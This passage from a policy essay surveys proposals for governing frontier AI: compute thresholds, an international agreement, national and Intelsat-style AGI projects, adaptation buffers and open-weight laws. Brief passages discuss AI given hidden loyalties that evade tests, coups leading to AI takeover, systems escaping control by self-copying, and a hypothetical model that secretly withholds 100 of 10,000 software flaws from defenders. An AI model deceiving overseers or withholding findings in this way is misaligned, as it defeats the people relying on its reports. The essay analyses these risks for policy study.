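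The history of deep learning supports their reasoning. AlexNet, attention and the transformer each took less than 10^20 FLOP to train, far below the threshold for approval. GPT-3, at 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, would have needed approval but would not have been banned. If the compute limits had existed since 2012, they would not have prevented any of these advances, and only the restrictions on research could have.

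Byrnes's basement project also falls below the agreement's limits. Its roughly ten H100s are fewer than the agreement allows anyone to keep, and two weeks of training on them would use about half the computation that requires approval. To detect the project, someone would have to find out what the researchers were working on.

Scher and colleagues think this is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Inspectors would check that approved training runs used only methods from an agreed list, and a new algorithm in such a run would count as evidence of forbidden research. But that estimate applies to the present kind of AI. Agents such as Mirendil's could increase the number of people to watch, and a new method might come from neuroscientists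 whom nobody had thought to interview.

An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Its members would control exports of chips and chipmaking machines. They could impose sanctions on countries that tried to build superintelligence and, if sanctions failed, use other means to disrupt the work.

The rules would also affect a good deal of ordinary science. A university with 17 H100s would have to move them to a monitored facility or get rid of one. A doctoral student would need permission for a $21,000 experiment, and might not get it if the experiment tested a new training method. Scher and colleagues would exempt systems for particular applications, such as self-driving cars, and hope to keep the restrictions narrow. But Bahdanau and colleagues invented their attention mechanism to translate long sentences, and nobody could have known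 that it would lead to GPT-3. A ban broad enough to stop the next such discovery would also stop a lot of harmless work.

Scher and colleagues list further drawbacks, including the loss of useful AI, damage to industry and financial markets, and the exposure of secrets during inspections. They concede that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They answer that, without an agreement, a private company will probably build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They also admit that governments don't yet have the political will for any of this, and suggest starting with measures that build trust and adding the limits in stages.

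### Protecting the leaders, or ignoring everyone else

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, soon responded to Amodei's essay by arguing that such rules would protect the companies they regulate. According to Freedom Bunker, he said that rules written for companies with large legal teams let those companies shape the rules and "close the club behind them". He also complained that Amodei said a great deal about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials who could stop it.

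Rules that spare small companies could still hold them back, because a growing company would take on the full duties just as it became a serious competitor. If audits and extra staff cost $20 million a year, that is 0.2 per cent of a $10 billion budget but 4 per cent of a $500 million one. Auditors might also be in short supply. The newsletter amuse on X warns that if only a few firms qualify, a company could run out of money while waiting for an appointment. To address this, the FRONTIER Act requires only the very largest developers to use licensed assessors, and has a government office review the market for assessors every year.

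In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei's September essay on different grounds. He thinks Amodei is sincere but says that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that embedded evaluators will lose their independence unless a government stands behind them. Amodei partly answers him in the November essay by calling for a law, but the details still give reason for suspicion. Although Amodei writes that federal law should set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts.

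Compute thresholds are a defence against the charge. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls them the best available tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation. A company that can spend $210 million on one training run can probably pay for an audit. The charge is therefore weak against a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, unless the duties are much heavier than those in SB 53. It is much stronger against Scher and colleagues' agreement, which would stop anyone from catching up with the companies that already own frontier models.

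A higher threshold strengthens the opposite objection, that the law ignores everyone below it. Some laws apply to small groups too. Heim and Koessler argue that criminal law and liability for damage shouldn't depend on compute, and Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. But a court can act only after the harm has happened, and a start-up with $10 million could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe. The European Commission can also classify a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

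Regulators could learn more about small groups from their suppliers, without burdening the groups with a large company's paperwork. Ten million dollars rents about 1,300 H100s for three and a half months, and a cloud company would notice such an order and could report it. Publishers of open weights could test, before release, how much a small team can improve their models with a few thousand dollars of further training. These duties would help regulators learn about companies like Mirendil and people who build on published models, but not about a group that owned ten chips and needed nobody else's model.

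## 2024–2026: One project, a few companies or many

Speed limits and compute thresholds would leave several companies competing at the frontier. Since 2024, an advisory commission in Washington and some researchers have proposed putting the most advanced work into a single project, run by one country or a group of countries. Others expect dangerous capabilities to spread whatever governments do, and would use the time before that happens to build defences.

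### A national project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve commissioners approved.

Existing companies would build it. The commissioners wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give the project's supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence purchasing. Suppliers have to fill DX orders before others, so a small company that wanted chips might be served last. But neither measure would forbid a rival project or help the government find one.

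Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who suggested the idea, explained it in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He thought the United States had to be first and should assume that China's progress could surprise it at any time. When the interviewer asked about losing control of AGI, he agreed that there were risks, but said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government. His answer did not address whether any owner could control it. The Singularity Institute had also wanted a particular group to be first, but its reason was what that group would understand about safety.

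Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists and described how a national project might operate in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They proposed a partnership between the government and the frontier developers, probably under the Department of Energy. The companies would do the research, and officials would supervise security, control of the AI and the chain of command. Investors would receive returns from any models the project could safely sell.

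Their main reason for government involvement is security. They believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer, so the country has no real lead until it protects its research. A former special forces operator told them how an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for more than six months. They withheld the method, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate.

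Harris and Harris also want the project to spy on and disrupt Chinese AI projects. They hope this would give the United States enough time to decide against building superintelligence if it looked impossible to control. They accept that disruption could escalate, but think China would try to sabotage an American project anyway.

Intelligence agencies have a good chance of finding a rival's largest data centres. Harris and Harris report that everyone they asked thought an American superintelligence project would use too much energy to hide. Byrnes's ten H100s, by contrast, would draw around 7 kilowatts, about the same as a home electric car charger. Agencies would not find a group using so little power by watching power stations and construction sites, whether it was in China or California.

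### An international project

CERN, the European physics laboratory, is a common model for an international AI project. Its member states pay for accelerators that scientists from many countries share. If governments set up an AI laboratory the same way, its own staff would build the AI and no private company would own it. However, CERN has no power to stop anyone from building an accelerator elsewhere, and it publishes its findings. A CERN for AI would need separate rules to detect or exclude outsiders, and if it published as freely as CERN does, outsiders could use its methods.

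Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argued that Intelsat was a better model than a physics laboratory, because AGI would have mainly commercial uses. Governments founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a worldwide satellite network. In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill turned the idea into a draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*.

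The treaty would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries that the chip industry depends on (the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea). Other countries, including China, could join later. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and each founder would keep part of the encrypted weights and have access to switches that shut down the data centres.

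MacAskill wanted to prevent any one country from controlling superintelligence while offering terms the United States might accept. The United States would own 52 per cent of the project and could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The other eight founders would own 15 per cent between them, so all nine together would have 67 per cent, just enough for a two-thirds vote.

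The check is weaker than it looks because companies' shares would carry no votes. Later members and companies could buy another 23 per cent of the shares. If companies bought all of these and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent. That would be enough without any other country's votes, although five other founders would still have to agree.

Members would promise not to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP without the project's approval. They would also have to let the project verify that an approved model could not automate much of AI research. Countries that stayed out but kept to the limit would get a share of the profits and could buy access to some models. Those that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

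The treaty's limit of 10^27 FLOP is a thousand times higher than the one in Scher and colleagues' agreement, and a run of that size costs about $2.1 billion at $3 per chip-hour. A company with $10 million could afford only about half a per cent of that compute, so it could work legally and without inspection. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, $10 million would buy the equivalent of a present-day 10^27 run in about five years, or in about three if it falls sixfold. The project could lower the limit as methods improved. Still, the treaty would mainly keep large developers from competing with the project for a time. MacAskill thought this temporary monopoly most valuable because it would let the project pause for months during an intelligence explosion.

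MacAskill only tentatively favours the idea. He became more hesitant after first writing the proposal, partly because he now thinks it more likely that an explosion driven by software alone would be fairly mild, and that companies would make their AI safe for ordinary commercial reasons.

### What merging would change

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared one Western project with several, looking at races, theft and power.

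The most obvious advantage of a merger is that it would end the race between Western companies. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, that could prevent many disasters. Hadshar and Davidson expected a smaller benefit, because teams inside the project might still race one another and regulation could restrain separate companies too. Competition also improves safety in some ways, since rivals look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible.

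The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A merged project could pool everyone's chips, and a larger lead would give the United States more time to be careful. If three equal companies merged, the project would have three times as many chips as each had alone. At the growth rates used earlier, leaders' effective compute increases about thirtyfold a year, so the extra chips would be worth about four months of progress. This gain would come only once, and a slow reorganisation could use it up. China might respond by merging its own companies, trying harder to steal the weights, or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. American politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it hard to pause near the end of the race.

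The case for merging at first looks stronger on theft. If five projects each have an independent 10 per cent chance of having their weights stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 41 per cent. One equally secure project would cut that to 10 per cent. But a single project would be a more attractive target, and if it had as many staff and buildings as all five combined, it would give thieves about as many ways in. Hadshar and Davidson thought that merging would do more to keep weights from criminals and small groups than from China, which has the resources to keep trying and would have an even stronger motive to do so.

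They worried most that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no competitor with the expertise to expose its misconduct, and it would have less reason to sell its best systems to everyone else. It would also work more closely with the government than several companies could. A well-designed project could have outside auditors and let many firms sell its models, but the people in charge could later abandon these policies. A company can't stop selling as easily when it has to keep up with competitors.

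Their best guess was that a merger would do more harm than good, though they thought nobody should be confident either way. The guess depends partly on their estimate that the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals is below 10 per cent. Someone who puts that risk at 50 per cent could accept the rest of their analysis and still want one project, if merging reduced the risk even modestly. They also listed other ways they could be wrong, for example if only a single project could be made secure enough.

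Hadshar and Davidson suggested another way to limit the leading AGI project without merging it with others. The leader would have to sell other AGI projects the weights of any model trained with at most a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. At today's growth rates, a tenfold gap is about eight months of progress. If progress became ten times as fast, the same gap would last less than a month, so the rule would shorten the leader's permitted lead just when a fixed delay of several months became most dangerous. The shorter lead would also give a careful leader less time for safety work.

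### Small groups on the inside

The small group that starts an intelligence explosion might already work at a frontier developer or in a government. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a few people might use advanced AI to seize control of a country. According to Forethought's summary, the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

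A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse or warn others. If AI systems do these people's work and obey one leader, that protection disappears. Davidson and colleagues also warn that someone could give an AI a hidden loyalty that tests fail to detect, and that the AI could pass it on to any successors it helped build. They add that a few people could keep the best systems for planning, hacking and weapons design to themselves.

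These dangers affect separate companies too, but merging the companies would make it easier to keep the best systems exclusive and would remove the rivals most able to find a hidden loyalty. A reader who commented on the summary added that a coup could lead to a takeover by AI. Plotters who don't trust other people would have to trust their AI with great power, and they could not ask many people to watch it.

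A company's leaders still depend on outsiders. They need new investment to pay for the next generation of chips, partners to supply and house them, and customers to justify the expense, though chips that are serving customers can't be used for research. Because of this dependence, suppliers and investors can learn what a company is doing, and a partner that owns the data centres can threaten to withdraw.

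They don't necessarily use this influence for safety. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave and Microsoft, the company's main investor, had offered them jobs. Microsoft had more influence than the board, but used it to support Altman. Investors who profit from speed may also press a careful company to hurry. This influence should also decline once AI can raise money and do a company's work by itself.

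### Using the lead to prepare

In 2025, Helen Toner, a policy researcher who was on the board that dismissed Altman, proposed a different use for a lead. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she distinguished policies aimed at the frontier from those aimed at a fixed capability. A government can watch the most advanced developers by tracking the largest computers, even as the frontier moves. But to stop amateurs from building a bioweapon, it has to restrict a fixed level of capability, which gets cheaper to reach every year.

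She compared this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch the enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. In the real world, the material for a bomb has stayed scarce. Even so, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, an international inspectorate and sometimes military confrontation.

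Toner used the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's arrival at the frontier and its wide availability. During this time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, or help power companies improve their security. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open versions, and researchers can do so by predicting dangerous capabilities earlier.

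Jamie Bernardi and colleagues had made the general case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They defined adaptation as reducing the harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent, and recommended it alongside controls on the capability itself. Adaptation can prevent harmful use, block the damage when someone does misuse AI, or help people recover afterwards.

Suppose a new frontier model can find serious flaws in the software that hospitals use. Its developer gives early access to the companies that maintain the software. They spend two months finding the flaws and writing fixes, which hospitals then start to install. Meanwhile, other developers publish a model that finds the same flaws. The table shows the share of hospitals still exposed when that model is published, if the same fraction of hospitals without the fixes installs them each month.

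| Time for half of the hospitals to install the corrections | Open model after 4 months | After 8 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 25% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 3 months | 63% | 25% | 10% |
| 6 months | 79% | 50% | 31% |

In 2026 open-weight models were about four months behind, so the first column is closest to the real situation. Eight more months would help a great deal, but so would installing fixes faster. Hospitals might also need to disconnect old machines that nobody can update from the internet, and keep backups and paper procedures for the attacks that succeed. A published fix can show attackers where the flaw was, so the slowest hospitals may be in danger even before the open model appears.

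Toner warned that the buffer might be too short, particularly if several threats arrived at once. A new technique could also make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would leave defenders with no buffer.

The hospital example works only if the first model does what the defenders ask. If it has goals of its own, it could report 9,900 of 10,000 flaws and keep the other 100 for itself. Because the developer has a lead, nobody else would have a model good enough to check its work. A longer lead would then prolong the time when the most capable system has no equal, while its owners ask it to inspect the defences against it.

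Toner says her argument does not cover AI that escapes human control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than they are. Bernardi and colleagues include loss of control among their examples, but in the case they consider, people hand over decisions to AI. Society might notice and correct a gradual handover, but it may not be able to recover if a system can copy itself and improve in days, so developers have to solve the problem of control before they run such a system. Secure software could still slow a weaker system that tried to escape.

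### Publishing the weights

On 12 September 2026, the day Amodei published his first essay on pacing, Jake Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, replied with *An open letter to Dario* (2026). He proposed a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public, which was meant to slow the companies down without protecting them.

Like Le Pogam, Gold thinks other regulation of the frontier will end up protecting the largest companies. He doesn't explain in detail why open weights would slow progress, but they would probably reduce profits. If any cloud company could sell a new model on the day of its release, the model's developer would find it harder to recover the cost of training and might spend less on the next model.

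His law would exempt models that a company uses only internally. A developer could therefore sell an old model and keep its best one for its own research, where a lead matters most in an intelligence explosion. If the law also covered internal models, no developer could keep such a lead for long, but careless groups would get each new system as soon as careful ones did. The adaptation buffer would shrink to whatever time the developer allowed before release. Developers also can't undo publication if someone discovers a month later that the model is dangerous.

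### If outsiders can't win, can follow, or can come first

If small groups can't win, a single project gains nothing by excluding them. Its supporters then have to show that a race between large companies is more dangerous than giving one organisation nearly all the power. Regulators need to find and inspect only a few companies, so Hadshar and Davidson's alternative of several projects under common rules looks fairly strong in this case. Defenders can also expect some warning, since each new capability appears first at a company that outsiders can watch.

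If small groups can follow within a year, merging the companies into one project could delay those groups considerably. Without open weights, a group with far less compute than the leader might need years to catch up instead of months, and longer still if the project also kept its methods secret. But a purely Western project would not stop Chinese companies from publishing their models. An international project could do so only if China joined or was willing to keep the same rules. Any delay would be useful for safety research and for protecting hospitals, provided the project didn't use it to get further ahead.

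If a small group can be the first to start an intelligence explosion, and do so without warning, it hardly matters how far the leading company is ahead of the others. Secrecy could still reduce the danger if the missing ideas came from the leading companies. In Bostrom's simple model, a small team is much less likely to succeed if it has to find every idea itself. But secrecy would have little effect on a method like Byrnes's, which researchers might find in published work on the brain.

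Neither the national projects nor the Intelsat treaty would reveal such a group, and a law about open weights would not apply until the group offered a model to the public. Defences would help only if people had already built them for other reasons, because nobody would know which capability to prepare for. The research restrictions in Scher and colleagues' agreement target this case, but inspectors would have to find the group first.
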